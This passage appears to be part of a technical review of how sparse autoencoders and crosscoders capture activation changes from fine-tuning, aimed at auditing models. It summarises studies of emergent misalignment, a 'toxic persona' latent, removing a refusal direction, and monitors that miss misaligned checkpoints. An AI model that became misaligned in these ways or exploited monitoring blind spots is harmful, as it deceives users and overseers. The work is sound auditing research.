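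If fine-tuning adds the same vector to every token, an auditor can overlook the change even when a crosscoder captures it. A crosscoder has a separate constant offset for each model, and these offsets can absorb the vector. The reconstruction then includes the change, but no latent represents it.

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so a fine-tuning change can build up across layers. If fine-tuning makes each of 20 layers add 0.1 in the same direction, δ has length 0.5 after five layers and 2 after twenty. Its squared length grows sixteenfold between those points, so a dictionary at an early layer has much less to capture. However, a change can matter without building up like this. For the risky-choice task, Wang and colleagues found that an adapter on one layer, somewhere around layers 20 to 30, worked as well as adapters on every layer.

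A change's effect on behaviour also appears to depend on its layer, not just its size. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that adding the average activation difference between fine-tuned and original models to the originals could also induce this behaviour. However, the added vectors had almost no effect at layers 24 and 25 of Qwen3.5-27B.

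Sensitivity to direction can be put more precisely. For a small change, the KL divergence between the old and new next-token probabilities is roughly

KL ≈ ½ h ‖δ‖²

where h is the curvature along the direction of δ, meaning how steeply the divergence rises as the activation moves that way. If one direction has seven times the curvature of another, a change along it has the same effect with a seventh of the squared length.

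In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, for example, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answers twice, once with instructions describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious, and extracted the main directions in which its activations differed. Adding these directions to the original model at increasing doses raised the share of misaligned answers from 0% to 45.4%, while nearly all answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length produced no misaligned answers at any of these doses. Nadaf also found that a related set of directions in the model's weights had about seven times the curvature of random ones. That figure may not hold for activations, and the study covers only one model.

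### Low rank and few parameters

Some of the evidence that researchers cite for small changes concerns rank or parameter count, neither of which measures the size of δ. The best-known example is the work of Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), who produced emergent misalignment with a rank-1 adapter, the simplest kind of LoRA adapter. Its contribution to a layer's output is

256 (a · h) b

where h is here the layer's input, a and b are learned vectors, and 256 is the scaling factor in their set-up. The adapter can only add multiples of b, so the change has a single direction at that point. But the factor of 256 can make it long, and later layers can spread it into other directions.

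*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) repeated this set-up on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with risky financial advice. The model again became misaligned on unrelated questions. It then seemed to recover after only 40 examples of safe advice and to resist a second round of bad training. This resistance depended on the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. A rank-1 change is enough to alter behaviour broadly, but the result depends partly on superficial properties of the training text.

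In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained only 13 parameters of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and receives a reward for correct ones. Its score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%. Another comparison in the paper uses a starting score of 88%, taken from earlier work, which would make the gain much smaller. Training the same 13 parameters on written solutions gave a score of 83%. These figures can't show that the activations changed only slightly, since one parameter can scale a vector of any length, and the paper doesn't use them as evidence of this.

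A dictionary's loss depends on the size of δ and on how often δ occurs. An auditor cannot tell from an adapter's rank or parameter count whether δ is small enough for the dictionary to miss.

### Changes along an existing latent

A small change need not end up in the error. Suppose that fine-tuning moves an activation along the direction of a latent that is already active:

δ = c d_j

If the encoder reads that direction accurately, so that w_j · d_j is about 1, and δ has little effect on the other latents, then the latent's strength changes by c and the reconstruction changes by c d_j, which is the whole of δ. This holds however small c is, as long as the latent stays active. The original model's SAE would capture the change without further training.

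Two papers give reasons to expect some fine-tuning changes to take this form. Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning often steers a model towards a representation that other parts of the model already use. When they trained Gemma to choose safe options, the tokens closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and words for "reduce" in several languages. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) found that trained steering vectors improved mathematical reasoning about as much as full fine-tuning for nearly every combination of model and dataset. Its interpretation is similar, but rests on the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify what the model already contains.

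Nadaf extracted his directions before any fine-tuning. Removing them from the activations throughout training on bad advice reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions left it at 27.5%. The model also failed to learn the bad advice, so the directions may be necessary for more than the spread of misalignment. In three models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice, the activation shifts pointed almost the same way, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. A dictionary with latents along that shared direction might capture all three changes.

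But a direction can exist in the model without being a latent in the auditor's dictionary. When Wang and colleagues trained vectors to stand for a hidden mathematical function, the vectors had little similarity to the obvious direction, from the function's code name to its real description. Vectors from different training runs for the same function also had fairly low similarity to one another. If several directions can produce the same behaviour, fine-tuning may produce a change along one that the dictionary represents poorly.

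A latent that is perfectly aligned with a fine-tuning change still captures none of it while the latent is inactive. For example, a latent for reckless advice is likely to be inactive when the original model answers an ordinary question about savings. If fine-tuning raises the latent's value but not past the threshold, the SAE assigns it a strength of zero in both models. The same increase would appear in full on a token where the latent was already active, so the share of the change that the SAE captures depends on the text the auditor gives the models as well as on the size and direction of the change.

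## Measuring the share of the activation difference a dictionary captures

An auditor can measure directly how much of a fine-tuning change a dictionary reproduces. If δ̂ is the dictionary's approximation of the activation difference δ, the captured share is

C = 1 − E‖δ − δ̂‖² / E‖δ‖²

C is 1 if the dictionary reproduces δ exactly and 0 if it predicts no change on any token. Computing C needs no further runs of either model, since the auditor already has the activations and their reconstructions for every token.

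### Captured share for each tool

When an auditor applies one SAE to both models, the part of δ that it misses is e_f − e_b. If the two errors have the same average squared size and correlation ρ, then

C = 1 − 2(1 − ρ) E‖e‖² / E‖δ‖²

Take errors with an average squared size of 20 in each model and a δ with an average squared size of 1, as in the earlier example. C then depends only on how closely the two errors agree:

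| Correlation of the errors | Missed part | C |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 4 | −3 |
| 0.975 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.9975 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

At a correlation of 0.9, the missed part is four times as large as the change, so the auditor would estimate δ more accurately by assuming that fine-tuning had changed nothing.

Thresholds can cause this. In the earlier example, a latent with a threshold of 5 switches off when its value falls from 5.1 to 4.9. If the activation moved only 0.2 along the latent's direction, the reconstruction is wrong by 4.9, and the squared error is about 600 times the squared change. If δ has this size on every token and the SAE reproduces it perfectly everywhere else, one such crossing in 600 tokens is enough to reduce C to zero.

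A negative C can also come from a reconstruction that exaggerates a real change. If δ̂ is three times δ on every token, the missed part has a squared size of 4 and C is −3. If δ̂ has a squared size of 3 and is unrelated to δ, C is again −3. The auditor can separate these cases with

r² = (E[δ · δ̂])² / (E‖δ‖² E‖δ̂‖²)

This is the captured share after multiplying δ̂ by the single number that fits best. It is 1 for the exaggerated change and 0 for the unrelated one.

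A crosscoder can express a difference only through its directions and offsets. Writing o_b and o_f for the two models' constant offsets (the decoder biases), the predicted difference is

δ̂ = Σ z_j (d_j^f − d_j^b) + (o_f − o_b)

If the two decoders are identical, δ̂ is zero on every token and C is exactly 0, however well the crosscoder reconstructs each model.

A difference SAE outputs δ̂ directly and is trained to minimize only the numerator of C, plus any sparsity penalty. Its explained variance is therefore the share of the difference it captures, except in how it treats the average shift. A difference SAE that explains 50% of the variance of δ has captured half the change. This figure isn't comparable with a crosscoder's explained variance, which is measured on the activations, so a crosscoder that explains 80% may have captured none of the change.

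### The average shift

Fine-tuning may move the activations by the same vector on every token. If m is the average of δ, then

E‖δ‖² = ‖m‖² + E‖δ − m‖²

The first term is the constant part of the change, and the second is the part that varies with the text. Subtracting the averages of δ and δ̂ before computing C can completely change the result.

An ordinary SAE adds the same offset to both reconstructions, so the offset cancels in their difference. The offsets of a difference SAE or a crosscoder can absorb m. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, the crosscoder's loss penalises the strengths of the latents but not the offset, so training can reach a lower loss by representing a constant shift in the offset rather than in a latent.

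Suppose that the constant part makes up 0.9 of δ's squared size and the varying part 0.1, and that a crosscoder reproduces only the constant part:

| Where the crosscoder holds the constant part | C | C without the offsets | C after subtracting averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the offsets | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| In a latent that is active on every token | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

An auditor who read only the first score would think the latents described most of the change in both cases. Subtracting the averages removes the misleading 0.9, but the resulting score doesn't distinguish a dictionary that has a latent for the shift from one that doesn't. The score without offsets does distinguish them, although it can be misleading if the latents partly cancel an offset that is too large. The auditor needs all three scores, particularly after narrow fine-tuning, where constant shifts are common.

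### Texts, positions and weights

C depends on the set of tokens it is averaged over. Suppose fine-tuning produces a general change with an average squared size of 0.1, and the dictionary reproduces 90% of it. Fine-tuning also produces a change in flattery, with a squared size of 25, which the dictionary misses entirely. If the change in flattery occurs on one token in a thousand of ordinary web text, the dictionary misses 0.035 out of 0.125 and C is 0.72. With the same models and dictionary, but in conversations where the change occurs on one token in ten, the dictionary misses 2.51 out of 2.6 and C is about 0.03.

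Choosing which token positions to include is harder because early tokens are unusual. Engels and colleagues left them out, but Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues found traces of narrow fine-tuning in them, so an auditor who drops them may discard good evidence. Computing C separately for the first token, the next few and the rest is safer.

C also gives more weight to tokens where the difference is large. Suppose δ has a squared size of 1 on 99 tokens, where the dictionary misses it, and 901 on one other token, where the dictionary reproduces it. C is then 0.90, even though the dictionary has captured the change on only one token in a hundred. Averaging the per-token shares gives 0.01, which is a better description here, but a few tokens with a tiny δ can pull that average far below zero. The median share avoids that problem. Long conversations likewise outweigh short ones unless the auditor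 averages within each conversation first.

### Massive activations

In some models, one direction accounts for nearly all the variance that a score measures. The usual cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few dimensions at a few token positions, often the first. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents on the middle layers of ten language models. They found that the first principal component, the direction along which a model's activations vary most, held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

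If w is PC1's share of the variance, the overall FVU is a weighted average:

FVU = w FVU_PC1 + (1 − w) FVU_rest

For Qwen-2.5-7B, w is about 0.999. The SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance because they reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, but they left 33% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. The overall score understated that error by a factor of about 890.

This affects some public dictionaries more than others. For the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs that Delisle and Tan checked, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) outside the first principal component was typically about twice the overall FVU. For the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, the two figures were typically within 5% of each other. OpenAI's SAEs rescale each activation before encoding it, which explains much of their agreement.

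Massive activations also use up latents. On the tokens where they occur, the SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B used about 63 of their 64 active latents to help reconstruct PC1. A fine-tuning change on such a token would have to compete for the one remaining latent. To avoid this, Delisle and Tan remove PC1 from the activations, train the SAE on what remains and add PC1 back to the output. This cut the error outside PC1 by a third for Qwen-2.5-7B, but by less than 5% for the other models.

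The paper doesn't measure the effect on δ, but its figures for Qwen-2.5-7B suggest how large it could be. If the activations' total variance is set to 100, PC1 accounts for 99.888 and everything else for 0.112. Suppose fine-tuning makes the PC1 component 1% larger, which adds about 0.0100 to the squared size of δ, and also causes a change in the rest of the activation whose squared size is 1% of the rest's variance, which adds about 0.0011. A difference SAE that reproduced only the change along PC1 would have a C of 0.90.

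In one of Delisle and Tan's crosscoder experiments, δ is known exactly. They trained on two copies of the same Pythia-1.4B activations, but doubled the PC1 component in the second copy. PC1 held about 96% of the variance, so δ was almost as large as the activations' own variation. Yet none of the crosscoders had a latent specific to one copy. Delisle and Tan counted a latent as specific to the second copy only if its relative length, on the usual measure, was above 0.9. A latent along PC1 only needs to be twice as long in the second copy, which gives a relative length of 2/3. The number of model-specific latents is therefore a poor substitute for C, since it can be zero even when δ is large.

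Leaving out the first token is simple but does not reliably solve the problem. It reduced PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9% to 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the share fell from 77% to 67%, and then to 15% when Delisle and Tan also excluded the other special tokens. Discarding PC1 would be a mistake because models depend on it. Fixing its value at the average raised Qwen-2.5-7B's prediction loss from 2.6 to 8.4. An auditor should instead report C with and without the dominant directions, including the main directions of δ, which may differ from those of the activations.

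### Measuring along one direction

Massive activations are an extreme case of a general problem. A high C shows that a dictionary captures most of the change by size, but the change in behaviour may come from a small part of it. If the auditor knows a direction u, of length 1, that causes the behaviour, it is possible to ask how far δ moves the activation along u and how much of that movement the reconstruction reproduces:

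C_u = 1 − E(u · δ − u · δ̂)² / E(u · δ)²

The overall score is again a weighted average. If w_u is the share of δ's squared size that lies along u, and C_rest is the captured share for everything perpendicular to u, then

C = w_u C_u + (1 − w_u) C_rest

Suppose that training against flattery produces an activation difference δ with an average squared size of 1. A change in the expected length and formatting of replies accounts for 0.90, and the crosscoder reproduces all of it. The crosscoder misses the other 0.10, of which 0.08 is scattered over many unimportant directions and 0.02 lies along u, the direction that controls flattery. The overall share captured, C, is therefore 0.90, and the share captured along u, C_u, is 0. A crosscoder that also captured the change in flattery would have a C of 0.92, so C hardly distinguishes a dictionary that captures the relevant change from one that doesn't.

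The direction u should come from an experiment on the models, because a direction taken from one of the dictionary's latents would favour the dictionary. For flattery, the auditor could average the difference between the original model's activations on flattering and frank replies. The auditor would then steer on separate conversations to test whether adding u makes replies more flattering and subtracting it makes them less so, with random directions of the same length as a control. The auditor would compute C_u on conversations not used to find or test u.

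Because C_u uses squares, it makes partial capture look better than it is. If δ̂ moves half as far along u as δ does on every token, C_u is 0.75. Dividing the average movement of δ̂ along u by that of δ gives a more intuitive one half, provided that the average for δ isn't close to zero.

If several directions can produce the same behaviour, as Wang and colleagues' experiments suggest, a single C_u may miss the direction that fine-tuning used. The auditor can instead compare the parts of δ and δ̂ that lie in the span of the known directions. A C_u near 1 doesn't guarantee a recognisable latent, because the captured difference may be spread over dozens of latents or contained in the offsets.

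This test requires a behaviour the auditor already knows about, so it is more useful for calibration than for finding unknown behaviours. If a dictionary has a C_u near zero for several behaviours that researchers deliberately trained into similar models, not finding a behaviour with it is only weak evidence that the behaviour is absent.

### Identical models and held-out text

An auditor can compare two identical models to check whether a tool reports changes that don't exist. C is undefined in this case because δ is zero, so the auditor measures the average squared size of δ̂ instead. An ordinary SAE passes automatically, since identical activations have identical reconstructions. A crosscoder may fail because training can leave small differences between its two decoders. If δ̂ has an average squared size of 0.2 for identical models and δ has an average squared size of 1 for the real pair,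 an appreciable part of the predicted change could be an artefact.

*Delta-Crosscoder* includes a test on identical models, in which each latent's two directions stayed nearly equal in length. Directions of equal length can still point different ways, so measuring the size of δ̂ would be a stricter check. Delisle and Tan also trained crosscoders on two identical copies of a model's activations. The standard crosscoder left about 37% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so a large reconstruction error does not show that two models differ.

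The auditor can extend the test by adding a known vector to one copy's activations, as Delisle and Tan in effect did when they doubled PC1. Retraining the crosscoder with shorter and shorter vectors would show how small a change it can capture. The vector should be added to only some tokens, since an offset could absorb a vector added to every token.

A dictionary with thousands of latents can fit peculiarities of its training text, including accidental differences between the models, so C tends to be too high on that text. Measuring C on held-out text of the same kind tests for this overfitting. Conversations of a different kind test whether the dictionary still captures the change where the auditor expects it to matter. Any averages the auditor subtracts should come from the training text, or the test text will influence its own score.

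Tokens from the same conversation resemble one another, so 100,000 tokens from 50 conversations provide much less evidence than 100,000 independent tokens would. Delisle and Tan handled a similar problem by resampling whole articles 1,000 times and recomputing their results. Resampling whole conversations in the same way would give an auditor a realistic range for C.

### A minimal reporting protocol

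The following protocol is a synthesis of these checks and not an established standard. A report of a dictionary comparison should give:

1. the layer, the number of active latents, the texts, the number of tokens and any positions left out;
2. the average squared size of δ as a share of the activations' variance, and how much of it is the average shift;
3. C on held-out text, with and without the offsets, and again after subtracting averages, with a range from resampling whole conversations;
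4. C on general text and, separately, on conversations where the behaviour of interest is likely;
5. C after removing the few directions that account for most of δ;
6. C_u for at least one direction that steering has shown to affect behaviour;
7. the size of δ̂ for identical models, if the tool is a crosscoder;
8. the captured share of two simple baselines, namely the average shift alone and a dictionary with random directions.

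The baselines are included because a moderate score may be easy to achieve. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained BatchTopK SAEs with frozen decoders, which prevented the SAEs from learning their directions. These SAEs still explained 27% or 43% of the variance, depending on how the researchers set the directions, compared with 80.5% for fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.49 on a test of editing the model's behaviour through individual latents, while fully trained SAEs scored 0.53. These figures are for activations, not differences, but they suggest that a C of 0.3 would be little reason to trust a dictionary's latents. The average shift is an even simpler baseline. If it accounts for 80% of δ, a dictionary with a C of 0.82 adds almost nothing to it.

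### What published comparisons report

Published comparisons tend to report figures other than C. *Delta-Crosscoder* comes close, since one term in its training loss is the squared size of the part of δ that its non-shared latents miss. That term, computed throughout training, is very similar to the numerator of C, but the variance figures in the paper's results are for the activations. Delisle and Tan likewise report the FVU of the activations, not of the difference, in each crosscoder experiment.

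Jacob and Santiago, two MATS researchers, trained a difference SAE with 18,000 latents on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. They judged it by its effects on the model's output. On one token, steering the base model with a single latent halved the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. This is good evidence that the latent matters on that token, but they don't report how much of the activation difference δ the dictionary explains.

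*SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* scores SAEs on each model's activations separately, using ordinary text from the Pile. A comparison of Claude models on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread reports the relative lengths of its crosscoder latents' directions and the number of latents specific to each model. Minder and colleagues use Latent Scaling to estimate how strongly each latent is present in each model, and also measure how much of the chat model's output the latents can restore.

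An auditor can't calculate C from these figures. Explained variance gives the size of each model's error, but C also depends on how similar the two errors are, and measuring that requires the activations of both models.

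## What dictionaries trained before fine-tuning pick up

Comparing two models takes the least compute when you reuse an SAE already trained on the original one. Researchers tested this in 2024 on Mistral 7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which both have open base and chat versions. They replaced the chat model's activations at a middle layer with reconstructions from the base model's SAE. The chat model then predicted text about as well as it did with reconstructions from an SAE trained on its own activations. The method failed on the first 2B Gemma model, where chat training had changed the weights by an unusually large amount.

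The successful tests left out extremely large activations, which the SAEs reconstructed very badly when they came from the other model. These occurred on fewer than 1% of tokens, but many of those tokens were at or near the start of a text, where narrow fine-tuning can leave clear traces. The researchers took the results as a sign that base and chat activations are often very similar, and asked what then makes a chat model refuse requests that a base model would not.

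### Similar errors in six pairs of models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a larger version of the test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on three layers of each base model, using general text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with 100 active on each token. Giving the base model chat conversations instead of general text raised the FVU by about five percentage points. Switching from the base model to the chat model on the same conversations added only two or three more. The Qwen pairs showed very little increase, which the researchers attribute to the many conversations in the base models' training data.

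Changing the text therefore increased these SAEs' reconstruction error more than changing the model did. The FVU figures don't show that the SAEs describe what chat training did, because two errors of similar size can still be very different. If the FVU were 0.15 on the base model and 0.175 on the chat model, and both models' activations had the same variance, the part of the activation difference δ that the SAE misses could be anywhere from about a thousandth of that variance to nearly two thirds of it.

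Galichin and colleagues also used a measure that does involve δ. Their Explained Ratio divides the SAE's error on the chat model by the difference between the models:

ER = E‖e_f‖² / E‖δ‖²

On general text, the ratio was between 0.3 and 0.7, using only tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. This is evidence that the SAEs captured part of δ. If an SAE missed δ entirely, e_f would equal e_b + δ, and the ratio would be at least 1 unless e_b happened to cancel part of δ.

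The ratio still leaves the captured share C undetermined, because C also depends on the correlation between the two errors. If the errors have the same average squared size, the possible values include:

| Correlation of the errors | C if ER is 0.3 | C if ER is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.94 | 0.86 |

The choice of tokens is a bigger problem for an auditor looking for small changes. When two activations of equal length have a cosine similarity below 0.9, the squared length of δ is more than a fifth of either activation's. Only 13% to 17% of tokens in the median model, depending on the layer, had a similarity that low. The measure works only where the change is large, because on a token where δ has 1% of the activation's squared length and the error has 15%, the ratio would be 15 whether or not the SAE captured the change.

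On the selected tokens, the two models also activated different latents. The number of latents active in both models, divided by the number active in either, was between 0.1 and 0.5. With 100 active latents per model, the models shared roughly 18 to 67 of them. Galichin and colleagues call this feature drift and argue that fine-tuning changes when existing concepts are active instead of creating new ones. Some of the difference may come from the encoder, since a small shift can push a latent into or out of the top 100. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would show how much of the difference arises this way.

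### Latents that control refusal and misalignment

To test whether the drifting latents mattered, Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. Earlier work had found a single direction that controls refusal, the average difference between the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless instructions. The researchers picked the base-model SAE latents whose strengths rose most on harmful instructions and looked for the combination closest to this direction.

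Even with 64 latents, the best combination had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the refusal direction, so it reproduced about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Removing this combination from the chat model's activations still reduced the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts from 100% to about 10%, as removing the true refusal direction did. Adding it made the model refuse about half of a set of harmless requests. For comparison, the researchers selected 64 latents in the same way from the base model's activations. Removing that combination left about 70% of responses safe, and adding it caused almost no refusals. The two sets shared only five latents.

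An auditor could therefore find refusal with an SAE that predates chat training, even though its latents represent the refusal direction poorly. However, the auditor would have to know which prompts to compare, and refusal is one of the most prominent behaviors that chat training produces.

OpenAI's work on emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad data leads a model to give harmful answers to unrelated questions, is harder to reconcile with the idea that important changes end up in the reconstruction error. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) ranks SAE latents by how strongly they steer the original model towards misalignment. In pre-training text, the top latent, #10, is most active on quotes from morally questionable characters. The jailbreak prompts (attempts to get round a model's rules) that activate it most try to change the character the assistant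 is playing. The researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent because it seems to represent a whole character and not a single trait. Galichin and colleagues summarise the work as showing that the original model already had such features and that fine-tuning on harmful data amplified them.

In this case, fine-tuning seems to have moved the model along a direction for which the dictionary already had a latent, so the change appeared in the reconstruction, where the researchers could find it. A dictionary trained before fine-tuning can therefore expose a change that matters a great deal for behaviour.

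It is unclear how often this happens. The researchers ranked latents by how much steering with them affected a misalignment score, so they had to know which behaviour they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't suspect misalignment would not have this ranking. A long enough search will also find some latents that make a model's answers worse for reasons unrelated to fine-tuning, though the texts that activate latent #10 make this explanation unlikely here. Villains are common in pre-training text, so a dictionary is likely to have a latent for them, but it is much less likely to have one for a false fact about an obscure company.

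A successful steering experiment also doesn't measure how much of δ the dictionary captures. Suppose movement along the persona latent accounts for 2% of δ's average squared size, and the SAE reproduces only this movement. C is then 0.02, although the auditor has found the cause of the misalignment. The other 98% may be harmless changes in style, or may include a second behaviour that nobody has tested for. Steering with the persona latent can't distinguish between these possibilities.

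### Four fine-tuning tasks on a small Gemma model

The drift in Gemma 3 1B is a better test of ordinary fine-tuning because the model learned everyday tasks rather than a striking new character. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) trained four copies of the instruction-tuned model. Three each learned one task from 2,000 examples (logical inference, school maths or refusing harmful requests), and the fourth learned to call software tools from 50 examples. Chopra then applied nine of the public Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, with three dictionary sizes at each of layers 7, 13 and 22.

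The activations of the original and fine-tuned models still pointed in nearly the same direction, but the lists of latent strengths did not. At layer 22, with the largest dictionary of about 262,000 latents, the average cosine similarities at the end of training were:

| Task | Activations | Latent strengths |
|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School maths | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.980 | 0.707 |
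| Tool calling | 0.976 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the SAE reveals a large change in meaning that the stable activations mask. If so, the dictionary would make small changes easier for an auditor to detect. But the two columns are hard to compare. If 95% of every activation's squared length came from one constant vector, two activations from unrelated tokens would have a cosine similarity of about 0.95. An SAE removes a constant offset before it computes the strengths, so the similarity between strengths has no such floor. Threshold crossings can lower it further without giving the auditor any information about what the change means.

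The change in the activations was also not especially small. For vectors of equal length, a cosine similarity of 0.96 means δ has about 8% of the activation's squared length, or 28% of its length.

Chopra next looked for the latents most affected. Chopra took the activation differences on up to 2,000 tokens, subtracted their average, and found the main directions in which the remainder varied, keeping enough to cover 90% of the variance, up to 50 directions. Chopra then added each direction, scaled to the typical variation along it, to 500 activations of the original model and ran the results through the SAE. Latents that switched on or off counted as flipped. For each direction that flipped unusually many latents compared with the others, Chopra collected the ten latents it flipped most often. A language model then sorted these latents' published descriptions into seven groups, including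 code, reasoning and safety.

Code latents formed the largest group at layer 22 after training on logical inference (40%) and school maths (25%), although neither task involves programming. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts. However, the percentages come from very few latents, four out of ten for logical inference and five out of twenty for school maths.

The claim that refusal training mostly affects early layers has a similar weakness. It is based on finding 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22, but the procedure takes ten latents per unusual direction, so only three directions passed the test at layer 7 and one at layer 22.

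The flipped latents would also have given an auditor little idea of what the model had learned. After refusal training, only two of the 30 flipped latents at layer 7 had safety-related descriptions, and none of the 10 at layer 22 did. Chopra also listed the latents whose directions were closest to the main directions of change, but their descriptions barely distinguished refusal training from the other kinds. At layer 22, two of these latents were related to safety after refusal training, two after training on logical inference, and three after training on tool calling.

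This may be because the dictionary captured the change in refusal under unhelpful names, or because the change ended up in the reconstruction error. Chopra reports neither the SAEs' error on the fine-tuned models nor the share of the drift that they reproduce, so the results don't show which explanation is correct. Subtracting the average drift also hides any constant shift. Measuring e_f − e_b on the same tokens would have required no further training.

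### SAE latents against hand-chosen directions

An auditor can decide in advance which directions matter instead of searching thousands of latents. Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did this for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they instructed the original model sometimes to show the trait and sometimes to show its opposite, and used the difference between the average activations as the trait's direction.

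They then fine-tuned four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and saved each model repeatedly during training. At every saved checkpoint, they ran 115 neutral prompts and measured how far the average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. A regression fitted to earlier, labelled fine-tuning runs turned these seven numbers into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. The researchers counted a checkpoint as dangerous if its actual rate was above 6%. They tested the monitor on 468 checkpoints from three new datasets, 217 of them dangerous, and compared it with monitors that had other inputs. The results with one type of regression, a random forest, were:

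| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| One "evil persona" direction | 14.7% | 8.4% | 0.932 |
| Length of the average shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| 256 SAE latents | 40.1% | 2.0% | 0.963 |

AUROC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen dangerous checkpoint higher than a randomly chosen safe one. For the other two types of regression, the SAE monitor missed 31.8% and 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed more of them than a monitor that used only the length of the average shift, a single number that requires no dictionary.

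This SAE was weak, though. It had only 256 latents for activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, while the smallest Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries have about 16,000. Its training took a few seconds and used a small sample. The researchers also passed the average of the 115 activations through it, and an average over many topics is unlike the individual activations that an SAE describes well.

Judging by the AUROC scores, the latents seem to have contained more information than one would infer from the miss rates. The version that missed 41.9% of dangerous checkpoints ranked checkpoints nearly as well as the trait directions did (AUROC 0.975 versus 0.989), but its predictions for many dangerous ones fell below the 6% line. Overfitting is a likely cause, because each regression had 256 inputs and only 156 labelled checkpoints to learn from. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a good SAE would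 lose the change in its reconstruction error.

The success of the trait directions is more informative, because they also come from the model before fine-tuning, like the latents, and seven numbers were enough. The choice of directions mattered. Seven directions for unrelated concepts such as humour and formality missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and random directions missed 43.9%. Nghiem and colleagues also fine-tuned models on harmful or harmless answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In the Llama model, training on the harmless answers moved the activations 72% as far along the trait directions as training on the harmful ones did, but the predicted rate of misaligned answers was only 21% as high. The pattern across the traits separated the two kinds of training better than the size of the change did.

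An auditor worried about flattery could calculate a sycophancy direction with little compute, and it might reveal a change that no latent describes. It would not help with a behaviour that nobody had thought to include. The monitor also needs labelled examples of dangerous fine-tuning, and it failed on models that were already misaligned when training began.

### Lower error, worse detection

Retraining an old SAE on the fine-tuned model would probably lower its reconstruction error, but that doesn't always make its latents more useful. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to tell AI-written text from human writing. They then trained one set of SAEs on this detector and another on the original model, starting both from public SAEs and using the same texts. Finally, they built simple classifiers that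 took only the SAE latents as input.

The SAEs for the detector left 3.4% to 5.2% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, compared with 11.3% to 15.5% for the SAEs on the original model. The classifier built from the detector's SAEs also did better on text like the training data, with an F1 score of 97.5 against 92.6 for the classifier built from the original model's SAEs. (F1 combines the share of AI texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are AI-written, and 100 is perfect.) But on the main test set of unfamiliar text, the detector's classifier scored 76.1 and the original model's scored 92.2. Even the classifier built from the public SAEs, without retraining them, scored 88.9.

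The reversal was less clear on a second outside collection. The two classifiers had about equal F1 scores there, but at a false-alarm rate of 5%, the one built from the detector's SAEs caught 61.5% of AI texts, while the one built from the original model's SAEs caught 85.5%.

The lower error is partly due to the detector, not the quality of its SAEs. Fine-tuning for a yes-or-no task seems to have made the activations much simpler, so a fall in FVU afterward may mean only that they have become easier to reconstruct. At layer 22, the detector's SAE needed about 7 active latents per token, while the original model's needed 74. The detector also scored only 75.2 on the unfamiliar text, so its SAEs reproduced a model that had learned patterns that did not generalize well.

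SAEs trained on the original model are more useful for catching AI-written text, but an auditor who wants to know what fine-tuning did to the detector would learn more from SAEs trained on the detector itself. In a version of the detector that Dugan and colleagues trained on academic peer reviews, one of the most influential latents was active on double colons after bold headings. This formatting occurred in 11 reviews written by people and more than 54,000 written by GPT-4o, which suggests that the detector had learned to rely on a formatting quirk.

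## What dictionaries trained on both models leave out

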